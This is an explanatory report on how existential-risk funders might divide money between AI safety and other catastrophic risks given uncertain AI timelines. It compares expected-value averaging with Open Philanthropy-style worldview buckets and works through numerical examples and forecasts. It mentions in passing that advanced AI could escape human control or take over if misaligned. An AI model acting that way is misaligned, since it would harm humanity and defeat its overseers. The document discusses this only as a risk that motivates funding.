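# Averaging or Separate Budgets: How Funders Should Handle Uncertainty About When Advanced AI Arrives

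## What is being decided, and why does the arrival date of AI matter to it?

Some philanthropic funds try to lower existential risk, the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone or does damage from which humanity never recovers. Such a fund has to divide a limited budget among several dangers. Advanced AI might escape human control, someone might release an engineered pathogen far deadlier than any natural one, or a nuclear war might start and cause a famine that might kill more people than the bombs. The fund's staff have to judge how likely each catastrophe is, how far money can lower the odds, and how much other donors already spend on preventing it.

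All of these also depend on when people expect AI to transform the world, and well-informed people disagree sharply about that. Two staff members may agree on every fact about pathogens and warheads and still want different budgets for them, because one expects the transformation by 2029 and the other in the 2050s.

Writers use several overlapping terms for advanced AI (artificial general intelligence, human-level AI, superintelligence) and often mean different things by the same one. This report uses "transformative AI" to mean AI capable enough to change civilisation. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offers some markers for it in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026). Such AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend, or it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological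 progress. Ord chose this threshold because it is the one that matters for planning. Most plans ought to pay off before AI reaches it, and plans that mature afterwards will probably be heavily disrupted.

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People often reduce it to one year, usually the median, by which they think arrival is as likely as not. An 80% interval gives more information. It runs from the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival to the year by which they see a 90% chance, leaving a 20% chance that the date falls outside it. A person's credence in a claim, such as "transformative AI will arrive before 2030", is the probability they assign to it.

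### Why the date changes what other work is worth

Suppose a grant funds a programme to build vaccine factories that could respond to an unknown pathogen. The work starts in 2027 and takes six years, after which the factories lower the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by the same small amount every year. If only the years before transformative AI arrives count, the programme's benefit is that yearly reduction multiplied by the number of years the factories have been in use. If AI arrives in 2030, the factories are half built and the grant has protected nobody. If it arrives in 2037, they have been in use for four years. If it arrives in 2067, they have been in use for thirty-four years, and the grant has done eight and a half times as much good as in the 2037 case.

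The other risks also have more time to cause a catastrophe if AI arrives later. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of striking in any year (a round figure, not an estimate) has about a 3% chance of striking within three years and about a 33% chance within forty.

This reasoning assumes that preparing for pandemics stops being useful once transformative AI arrives. That could happen, since vaccine factories will not help if the arrival goes badly enough, and if it goes well, AI may supply better defences than any grant could buy today. But a world with transformative AI might still suffer pandemics, perhaps more easily engineered ones, and the factories would then be useful. The date also matters less for work that can be done quickly. For example, a stockpile of protective masks that a fund can buy this year loses little value if AI comes in 2030. An early date therefore mainly weakens the case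 for slow work, and only to the extent that AI makes that work obsolete.

Ord illustrates how large the discount might be with a book on existential risk, which needs about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it. Ord sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If the book is worth nothing when AI comes first and its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without AI. Ord thinks a slow project can often lose that much and still be better than the alternatives, and guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. For someone who puts the chance of AI arriving within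 five years at one half or more, the same book would lose at least half its expected value.

The date also matters within the AI budget. Ord also points out in the Forethought essay that work on AI safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the return on doing it early. Sometimes this effect is larger than the risk of finishing too late. AI work is still worth funding if the date is late, because there is time for things that take years to develop, such as new research fields and the training of students. The date changes how much an urgent AI project is worth relative to a slow project on something else.

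### How far apart the forecasters are

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has long been associated with early dates. In March 2026, Ord reported Kokotajlo's forecast for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The single most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, here meaning AI that could take over if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, which he had not changed by July, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

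Both distributions are wide, and Ord thinks much of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. One person says AI could transform the world within a few years, while another says it is more likely to take ten or twenty years than a few. Both statements are true under Ord's distribution.

Disagreement remains even among colleagues who share a model. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This milestone comes before transformative AI, and the dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

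| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three nearly agree about how soon advanced AI could arrive, with 10% dates within five months of one another, but their 90% dates are forty years apart. The late end of the range matters a great deal to a fund considering vaccine factories, because most of the years of protection fall there.

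In November the group moved its dates earlier, mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their probabilities that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. That event is close to the one Kokotajlo forecast in March. The March figures therefore no longer reflect what Kokotajlo believes.

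Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower course. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, on 27 November 2026. They disagree most about whether AI can speed up AI research so much, on a roughly fixed stock of computer chips and data, that about ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he finds the evidence too thin for a higher estimate, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to automate their research fully in 2027, and that AI's present weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn, will disappear fairly quickly after that.

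Other forecasts from the same month fall between these, though few concern quite the same event. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Superintelligence means AI that outdoes people at practically everything. Patel, who had argued for more than a year that poor learning abilities were holding AI back, now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*).

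Forecasts from outside this circle vary even more. Ord cites surveys from 2022 and 2023 of thousands of researchers who had presented at the main AI conferences. They forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the 80% intervals of their combined answers stretched from years to centuries. Those answers may put the date too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked earlier predictions and found that both AI experts and professional forecasters had expected slower progress than the past 18 months brought.

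A fund cannot simply copy any of these numbers into its budget. Several of them assume that nobody slows AI down, but the fund needs the chance of arrival given whatever pauses and treaties come about. The numbers also refer to different events. Mowshowitz separates, among others, the date when an AI system with a given capability exists, the date when it affects the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. If vaccine factories lose their use, they will lose it at one of the later dates, not on the day a laboratory finishes training a model, and nobody knows how long the gap will be.

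Even so, a rough calculation shows how much the disagreement affects the value of a grant. Suppose the research explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed counts as the arrival of transformative AI, and that Erdil gives it a 15% chance of happening within three years and Kokotajlo 55%. A three-year project that is useless if AI comes first keeps 85% of its value by Erdil's forecast and 45% by Kokotajlo's, so it is worth nearly twice as much by Erdil's. A project that helps only if AI arrives within the three years is worth nearly four times as much by Kokotajlo's forecast as by Erdil's. The gap for slow projects widens if the fund also counts the years of use after completion, since Erdil's forecast leaves far more of them. The difference in probability is easily enough to reverse a fund's ranking of two grants of similar merit, although Patel reports that the two guests did not regard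 it as huge, and it may not be for the question of whether society needs a plan.

### Two ways to divide the money

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is empirical, meaning that it is about facts. There is a right answer, and people will eventually learn it, although Ord doubts they will until it is happening. Moral uncertainty is about what matters or what one ought to do, such as whether a hen's suffering matters as much as equal suffering in a person. Two people can know all the facts about hens and still disagree on that question.

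Large donors face both kinds together. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, advises donors and makes grants across causes as different as malaria and factory farming. It sorts its debatable assumptions into worldviews, which are sets of moral, factual and methodological beliefs that each favour one kind of giving. Its *Worldview Diversification* currently lists four. One gives priority to measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people. The others give priority to preventing rare global catastrophes, to scientific and technological progress, and to including animals in moral concern. Because the organisation sees no neutral scale for ranking these worldviews, it divides resources among them instead of backing the one that looks best. A bucket is the share of a budget that a funder reserves for one worldview and spends by that worldview's standards.

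None of the four depends on when AI arrives. But a fund whose staff disagree about timelines could use the same method by dividing its money among timeline camps. Each camp is a group, or an imagined representative, that holds one view of when AI will arrive and would spend accordingly. The camp that expects AI within three years would get a bucket and would probably put most of it into urgent AI work. The camp that expects AI in the 2040s or later would get another, and could pay for vaccine factories and arms-control institutions without having to show that they would still be worthwhile if AI arrived in 2028.

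The alternative is expected-value integration. The fund settles on one probability distribution over arrival dates and scores each possible grant by estimating its value under each date, weighting those values by the dates' probabilities, and adding them up. It then funds the grants with the highest scores. No camp has its own budget, so late dates affect the decision only through their weight in the scores. The vaccine factories get nothing if urgent AI work scores best at every step until the money runs out.

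Mowshowitz holds that a plan is bad if it assumes the decisive events will come after 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they do. A single funder could try to meet that standard by averaging over the possible dates or by giving each timeline camp its own budget. The choice matters because the two methods can produce very different lists of grants from the same forecasts.

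## How would each method split the same budget?

In this example, a fund has $100 million to split between AI work, which is research and policy that aim to make advanced AI safe, and other work, which aims to prevent pandemics, nuclear war and similar catastrophes. The fund considers only two possible futures and assigns each a credence of one half. In the short world, transformative AI arrives within a few years, and in the long world it takes decades. All the numbers in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of what real grants achieve.

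| Units of good per dollar | Short world | Long world | Expected value at 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Other work | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

A unit can be any fixed amount of good, such as a tiny reduction in existential risk, as long as it is worth the same in both worlds. AI work does more good per dollar in the short world because few people will have had time to work on the problem. Other work does less good there because AI arrives before most of it has produced its benefits.

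### If every dollar does as much as the last

The last column weights each yield by the credence in its world. AI work yields an expected 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 units per dollar, and other work yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. If returns are constant, each dollar moved from other work to AI work gains an expected 3.5 units. Expected-value integration therefore puts the whole budget into AI work, for an expected 600 million units.

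Under separate budgets, each timeline camp gets $50 million. The short-timeline camp funds AI work, which it values at 10 per dollar, compared with 1 for other work. The long-timeline camp funds other work, which it values at 4 per dollar, compared with 2 for AI work. The expected total, in millions, is 50 × 6 + 50 × 2.5 = 425, which is 29% less than averaging achieves.

In the long world, the buckets do better than the all-AI budget, producing 300 million units instead of 200 million. In the short world, they produce 550 million instead of 1,000 million. Since the two worlds are equally likely, the buckets produce 175 million fewer units on average, though a fund that dislikes risk might still prefer their narrower spread.

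AI work would be worth more per dollar even if the fund thought the short world fairly unlikely. If p is the fund's credence in the short world, a dollar of AI work is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, and a dollar of other work is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. AI work is worth more when 2 + 8p > 4 − 3p, which is when p is above 2/11, or about 18%. A fund that thought the long world four times as likely as the short one would therefore still spend everything on AI work.

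Near that threshold, though, a small change in a fund's probability estimate moves its entire budget. Suppose the short-timeline world is the one in which the research explosion that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about happens. A fund that shared Kokotajlo's view would give all $100 million to AI work. A fund that put the probability at 15%, the middle of Erdil's range, would give it all to other work, but if it raised its estimate to 20%, it would move all the money to AI work. Few funders would want to move their whole budget over five percentage points, and they do not have to if returns diminish.

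### If each dollar does less than the one before

Returns diminish in most fields because the best opportunities usually get money first. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to expect that, when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. Suppose a solution might take $1 million, $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, and each looks equally plausible. Every tenfold increase in spending then adds the same chance of success. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) predicts the same pattern for whole fields made up of many unlike problems, such as research or lobbying, and cites supporting data on drug approvals and past research progress.

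To apply this to the example, let the value of each kind of work be its yield figure times the natural logarithm of the millions spent on it. The next dollar is then worth the yield divided by the amount already spent, so doubling a field's budget halves the value of its next dollar. The averaging fund keeps spending wherever the next dollar does more good, and stops shifting money when the two fields are level. If x is the number of millions that go to AI work, that happens when

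6 / x = 2.5 / (100 − x)

which gives x = 100 × 6 / 8.5 = 70.59. The fund puts about 71% into AI work and 29% into other work. Nobody had to tell it to diversify. It did so because the best remaining pandemic grant eventually beats the next AI grant.

Buckets now come much closer to the best split. Suppose each camp divides its $50 million separately, in proportion to the yields it expects. The short camp divides its money 10 to 1, with $45.45 million for AI work and $4.55 million for other work. The long camp divides its money 2 to 4, with $16.67 million for AI work and $33.33 million for other work. Together they spend $62.12 million on AI work and $37.88 million on other work.

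A percentage loss of value would mean little here, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. A better measure is how much smaller the averaging fund's budget could be before it did no better than the buckets. Multiplying both of its spending figures by a factor k changes its expected value by (6 + 2.5) × ln k. The gap between the two splits is

6 × ln(70.59 / 62.12) + 2.5 × ln(29.41 / 37.88) = 0.134

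and dividing by 8.5 gives 0.0158, so k is e^(−0.0158), or 0.984. An averaging fund with $98.4 million would do as well as the buckets do with $100 million. The buckets waste about 1.6% of the money.

Separate budgets waste more if each camp can see what the other is doing. The long camp wants a third of the whole $100 million to go to AI work, sees that the short camp has already put in $45 million, and moves all its own money to other work. The short camp wants only 9% of the total to go to other work, sees $50 million there, and moves all its own money to AI. Each camp acts reasonably by its own standards, but their choices offset each other and the budget ends up split 50/50. The same calculation gives a loss of about 8.4% of the budget.

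| Returns | Method | AI work | Other work | Loss against averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Averaging | $100m | $0 | none |
| Constant | Two equal buckets | $50m | $50m | 29% of expected value |
| Diminishing | Averaging | $70.6m | $29.4m | none |
| Diminishing | Buckets planned in isolation | $62.1m | $37.9m | 1.6% of budget |
| Diminishing | Buckets that react to each other | $50m | $50m | 8.4% of budget |

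The isolated buckets miss the best split because their sizes reflect only how likely each world is, while averaging also factors in how much money can achieve there. The yields add up to 11 in the short world and 6 in the long one. With equal credences, isolated buckets would therefore match the averaging fund's 71/29 split exactly if the short camp received 11/17 of the budget, about 65%, and the long camp received the rest.

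With diminishing returns, the averaging fund also no longer switches suddenly at 18%. It puts 47% of its budget into AI work at a credence of 15%, and 73% at a credence of 55%. Choosing between Erdil's forecast and Kokotajlo's still shifts about a quarter of the budget, but no longer all of it.

### What other donors have already spent

The logarithm applies to all the money in a field, including money from other donors. Suppose other donors already spend $250 million on AI work and $50 million on other work (also invented figures). The fund's $100 million brings the total to $400 million, and the best division of that total is $282 million for AI work and $118 million for other work. The fund should then give only $32 million to AI work and $68 million to other work, although its beliefs about timelines have not changed.

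A tenfold difference in risk between two causes does not settle where the next person or dollar should go. Ajeya Cotra reasons this way about careers in *Ajeya's quick takes*. Cotra puts existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%, largely deferring to a colleague on the biological figure, which already allows for fairly short timelines. Even so, Cotra thinks a number of generalists should probably move from AI to biosecurity, because it is much more neglected and has plenty of straightforward work to do, such as detecting pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment.

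The logarithm makes the first dollar in a field infinitely valuable, so it guarantees some money to both kinds of work even where one deserves none. It also can't represent problems on which small sums achieve nothing. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, instead used an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Their imaginary funder averages the chance of success across possible arrival dates, weighting each date by its probability. When this funder starts with less money, its best strategy in the model is to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. With such a curve, splitting a modest budget into buckets could leave each one too small to accomplish much, and the loss would then be larger than 1.6%.

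Their results also show that timelines can strongly affect the pace of spending within AI work. If safety is hard and the median arrival date is 2030, the best plan is to spend about 35% of the endowment a year over the rest of the 2020s. With a median of 2040, the figure falls to about 8%.

### Where the yields come from

A real fund would have to estimate the four yields before averaging them. Delay is the easiest part to account for. As with Ord's book, a 1 in 5 chance of being too late removes only a fifth of a project's value. Ord made the point more strongly in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, arguing that even a project that loses half its value to early AI is worth choosing if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the quick alternative. The arithmetic is correct, but a fund would need good evidence for a multiplier that large,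 and people who propose ten-year projects tend to be optimistic about them.

*Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models the same trade-off. In one example, the best fast interventions do five times as much good as slow ones in the first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. The model uses these figures and a timeline distribution to calculate how much to spend on each kind every year. It also includes a chance that the funder gets a year's warning of AI's arrival and spends everything left on fast interventions.

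For work such as the vaccine factories, the fund also has to average the years of protection. Suppose AI arrives after 3 years in the short world and 40 in the long one. The factories take six years to build, so they give no protection in the short world and 34 years in the long one, an average of 17. A stockpile that is ready after one year gives 2 and 39, an average of 20.5. The factories average only 3.5 years less because nearly all the protection from either project comes in the long world. With a full probability distribution, the fund calculates the average by adding up the probability that AI has still not arrived in each year after the project is finished.

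Some analysts count only the years before a fixed date. A participant in the online discussion *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects* compared AI work with preparing alternative foods for a nuclear war, and looked only about 20 years ahead, partly because early AI would leave fewer years under nuclear threat. In the example, that cut-off leaves 14 years for the factories and 19 for the stockpile, so it penalizes slow work somewhat more than averaging does.

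The hardest part is accounting for how AI changes the other risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could reduce most of them, so delaying it could raise the danger from engineered pathogens and other future technologies. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) also argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could end biological risk, but predicts that the period before that will be unusually dangerous. Nobody today knows how to build a pathogen that would kill everyone. If AI compresses a century of progress in biology into a decade, somebody might know how by 2036, even if every AI system refuses to help directly, and governments would have had far less time to prepare.

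Readers of that post objected that AI could speed up defences too, and that developers could steer it towards uses such as monitoring for biological threats. The disagreement matters for the budget because, if the years just before transformative AI are the most dangerous, other work is worth more in the short world than the example assumes. A commenter in *Contra MacAskill on saving money* concludes that resilience work, such as factory pilots and growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions, should be well advanced before that period begins because it takes a long time.

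If the short-world yield of other work in the table were 5 instead of 1, the expected value of that work would rise from 2.5 to 4.5. Under constant returns, the averaging fund would still spend everything on AI work, and would do so until that yield passed 8. Under diminishing returns, its split between AI work and other work would move from 71/29 to 57/43.

Funders can also raise that yield themselves by choosing different projects. Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to animal products, faces the same problem in a cause outside existential risk. Conrad (2026) argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that a 25–60% chance of transformative AI within five years should already be changing what funders outside AI support. For instance, if AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, regulation may become the obstacle, so advocacy on regulation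 looks more promising than it did before.

A fund with strict buckets can miss projects of this kind. Suppose one yields 9 units per dollar in the short world and 3.5 in the long world, with constant returns. The short camp rejects it because AI work yields 10, and the long camp rejects it because other work yields 4. Its expected value is 6.25, higher than any other option's, so an averaging fund would give it the whole budget.

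### Early AI is more neglected

Cotton-Barratt also worked out how much neglectedness should favour preparing for early AI. The 2015 report compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in the 50 years after that. The relative value of a little extra work on the early case is the product of three ratios, and researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of each:

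- the probability of early arrival relative to late arrival, with a median estimate of 0.22
- how relevant today's work would be to the early problem compared with the late one, with a median of 1.5
- how much work the late problem would eventually receive compared with the early one, with a median of 10

The product is 3.3, so work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though the authors' colleagues thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely. The main reason is that many people will have time to prepare for late AI, while only those already working on the problem can prepare for early AI.

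That calculation assumes today's work attracts no further work. Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially and anything that enlarges it now keeps it proportionally larger later. In that model, the late case was about one and a half times as valuable. The inputs were uncertain, since two of the three medians came from only five guesses each. Multiplying the lowest estimates together gives a ratio of 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Since 2015, early arrival has come to look much more likely, but far more people are preparing for it, and these changes affect the ratio in opposite directions.

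Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tentatively concludes that funders trying to prevent an AI takeover should concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. It uses "leverage" for the good that resources can do if a given timeline turns out to be real, which is what the yields in the example measure. Researchers who can start today may well have the most leverage if AI research is fully automated by 2027. But it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, before new organisations exist and new researchers have trained. Neither the short camp nor the long camp in the example represents a date near 2035, so a fund with only those two buckets might overlook the scenario in which its money does the most good.

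The note's estimates of the risk from other catastrophes are only modestly higher if automation comes later. Its two researchers each guessed the chance that a catastrophe such as war or an engineered pandemic ruins the following century, assuming humanity avoids both an AI takeover and an extreme concentration of power. One went from 3% for automation in 2027 to 5% for 2045, and the other from 1.5% to 4.5%. They present these as rough guesses, but both see some risk from such catastrophes even if automation comes early.

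### How far to lean towards the short world

Ord argues that a planner can neither wait for certainty about the arrival date nor pick the most convenient date that some expert finds credible. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord compares the planner's position to that of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build defences against the lava. It should also start building the defences, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late.

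Ord argues for putting somewhat more into short timelines than their raw probability would justify, because the world will be least prepared if transformative AI comes soon. In his essay for Forethought, he urges governments, academics and civil society to do much more to hedge against an early arrival. But he thinks people who work on making AI go well are already hedging strongly, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early arrival. A reader of the essay replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, but granted that work on improving the future beyond mere survival might have more leverage if AI comes late.

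An averaging fund that follows Ord's advice has to avoid counting poor preparation twice. It is part of why AI work yields 10 in the short world, and that yield already makes the fund act as if the short camp owned 65% of the budget. If the fund then raised its credence in the short world from 50% to 65% as a hedge, AI work's share would rise from 71% to 78% without any new evidence or argument.

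Ord also thinks somebody should be working on each plausible date, though no single organisation has to cover them all. In his view, people with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should not drop it because AI might arrive first. How much a fund should hedge therefore depends on what other funders are doing. If most AI donors are already preparing for 2028, the next dollar of AI money may do more good in a research field that will take until 2036 to mature.

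## Why did Open Philanthropy divide its money into buckets?

Equal buckets could not beat averaging in the example, because it scored both methods by expected value, which averaging maximises. A funder who prefers buckets must therefore think that expected value leaves out something important, or that nobody can calculate it properly for the choice at hand. Open Philanthropy had both worries. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive, explained them in two posts, from December 2016 and 2018. The posts deal with animals, poor people and future generations, and neither proposes a bucket for an AI timeline.

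### The case for backing a single worldview

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) starts with the argument against splitting the money. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is then 25% better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life, at one cent per year.

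Someone who values a year of a hen's life as highly as a year of a person's should think the hen campaigns are 10,000 times as good as malaria nets, and someone who values the person's year 100 times as much should still think the campaigns are 100 times as good. But if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns achieve nothing. Only a narrow range of moral weights would make the two causes about equal, so one is probably far better than the other. A funder that doesn't have to worry about going bankrupt could give all its money to whichever cause it guesses is better.

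Karnofsky's first reply is that returns diminish. He guessed that in causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, once spending passes tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money does only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5X of good if spent on the best one and X if spent on any other. Spending the whole budget on the best yields 2 × 5X = 10X, while an even split yields 5X + 9X = 14X.

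The even split has a larger advantage if the funder has misjudged the worldviews. Suppose one of the ten is actually worth 1,000X and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which ones. The even split then yields about 1,011X. The all-in bet has only a one in ten chance of backing the 1,000X worldview, and its expected yield is about 208X.

This is a good argument for spreading money, but a funder can do that without buckets. The averaging fund in the example made the same kind of calculation when it put 29% of its budget into other work. As Karnofsky noted, the argument also fails if the best grants under one worldview are better by orders of magnitude. The hen figures suggest that they might be.

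Karnofsky's second reply treats the worldviews as the values of different people instead of rival guesses about the same quantity. Some people might care about animals as much as humans, and others not at all, and no amount of learning would change their minds. Before anyone knows who will be rich, they might all agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will also fund the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall off. Karnofsky thought the rich person would lose only about half of what they could have achieved by their own values, while the others would gain a great deal. A funder torn between these values could follow such an agreement.

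Karnofsky also listed practical benefits. A fund with experienced staff in several causes can expand quickly in one of them if it changes its mind, and it can advise donors who hold different views. It can also learn more from its record, since one failed long-shot bet might be bad luck, but ten with no success probably mean the fund chose badly. These benefits apply to large organisations, and Karnofsky did not think someone giving $100,000 a year should diversify in this way.

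### Four objections to a common metric

In Open Philanthropy's 2018 update on cause prioritisation, Karnofsky called the alternative to buckets the "default approach". A funder chooses one unit of good, estimates how much of it each grant buys, and funds the best grants. This means taking expected values over moral questions as well as factual ones. For example, a funder might think there is a 50% chance that a chicken's interests count 1% as much as a person's and a 50% chance that they count for nothing. On average, a chicken then counts 0.5% as much as a person. Helping 300,000 chickens is worth as much as helping 1,500 people, so the funder would choose it over a grant that helps 1,000 people. If the chicken grant helped only 100,000 chickens, it would be worth as much as helping 500 people, and the funder would choose the other grant.

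But the answer depends on the unit. That calculation fixed the value of a person and asked how much a chicken might be worth. The fund could just as well fix the value of a chicken. A person is then worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the second. The average is about 500 million chickens per person, so helping 300,000 chickens now does less good than helping one person, even though the two views and their probabilities haven't changed. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it. If the two views really have no unit in common, philosophers call them incommensurable.

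Another objection concerns people who doubt the method itself. Some donors leave chickens out because they distrust numerical guesses about moral weight, especially guesses that mostly reflect ignorance, and they fall back on conventional views. A fund could assign a probability to this distrust being justified and include it in the calculation. But it would then be using the method to decide whether to trust the method, which Karnofsky called question-begging. He saw the same problem with the "long-termist" worldview, which rates grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects. Its critics distrust speculation about the distant future, and a fund can hardly use an expected-value calculation to assess that complaint fairly when a speculative figure for future generations dominates the result.

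Karnofsky also expected the default approach to push the organisation into a single cause, or close to it, which would create practical problems. If it gave only to animal causes, its influence on other philanthropists would depend on how well a very small field did. If it gave only to long-termist causes, it could rarely see whether its grants had worked.

The last objection is an intuition that Karnofsky called the "outlier opportunities" principle. A fund should take an opportunity to do an unusually large amount of good according to one plausible worldview if that means giving up only a modest, ordinary amount of good according to another. In his example, a fund has $100 million and the following options, and a chicken-year counts as 0.5% of a human year.

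| Use of money | What it buys | Human-year equivalents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns | 1,000 chicken-years improved per dollar | 5 |
| GiveWell's top charities | 1 human year improved per $500 | 0.002 |
| A rare-disease treatment, available once | 2 million human years improved for $1 million | 2 |

The treatment is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the usual ways of helping people, but it scores only 40% as well as the cage-free campaigns, so a funder using the default approach would turn it down. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

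If the fund believes its figures, it gives up the equivalent of 3 million human years by paying for the treatment, which is a lot to lose for an intuition. The intuition is more persuasive if the fund doubts the 0.5%, since the campaigns come out ahead only because of that number. Karnofsky admitted that it was unclear how to apply the principle in practice, but he suggested that the first money spent on any worldview might often qualify, because it pays for staff who can find the very best grants.

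Splitting the money equally between the animal-inclusive and human-centred views would partly answer all four objections. Karnofsky called this solution "blunt and unprincipled" and used it only as a starting point.

### How large each bucket should be

The simplest improvement is to set the shares by credence. Open Philanthropy suggested measuring credence in a worldview by something like the probability that one would endorse it after long reflection.

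The second consideration is how much is at stake if a worldview is correct. Suppose a fund has 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, but B's best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if B is correct as A's would if A is correct. Dividing the money by credence alone would give B a fifth of it. Maximising expected value would give B everything, at least until returns diminished, because B's grants would have 250 times the expected value of A's (0.2 × 1,000 against 0.8 × 1). Karnofsky expected to give a worldview like B more than its share by credence, but less than maximising expected value would.

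The third consideration is what representatives of the different worldviews would agree to if they could bargain. One might speak for long-termists and another for "near-termists", who want to do good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. They might agree that long-termist buckets get more money if the estimated risk of civilisation's permanent collapse within a century rises above a certain level, and near-termist buckets get more if it falls below a second, lower level. Both could expect to gain, because each would have more money when it was most useful to them.

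Karnofsky went further and proposed honouring "fairness agreements", the bargains that the representatives would have made before they knew much about the world. If the risks have turned out larger than anyone could reasonably have expected, long-termists now get more than their original share, as though they had agreed to this in advance.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on these shares at Open Philanthropy, described a difficulty with fairness agreements in a 2021 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Such an agreement needs a starting point from which to measure surprise, and nobody knows where to put it. Factory farms hold a horrifying number of animals, but whether that is more than one should have expected depends on the starting point. If the bargaining takes place at the beginning of the universe,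 long-termists would trade away their influence in almost every possible universe for more influence in the very largest ones. They would then have little claim on the money in our universe, because it could have been larger. Cotra's favourite solution was to ask what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy had expected in about 2010, and to give more to the causes that had since surprised them. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through some kind of fairness agreement.

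In these deals, long-termists and near-termists keep their separate aims, but they need a shared estimate of the chance of collapse to tell whether a deal has been triggered. Neither side can spend money based on its own estimate.

Open Philanthropy did not have a formula for combining all this. Staff would each propose shares and discuss their differences, and the final decision would rest with the funders of Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied the money. Karnofsky did describe what he thought likely over the next few years:

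- at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist work, including AI risk and pandemic preparedness
- about 10% for "straightforward charity", meaning help for people in need that does not rest on exotic or speculative claims, and in practice GiveWell's recommendations
- at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, which could overlap with the other buckets
- a substantial amount, not yet settled, for farm animals

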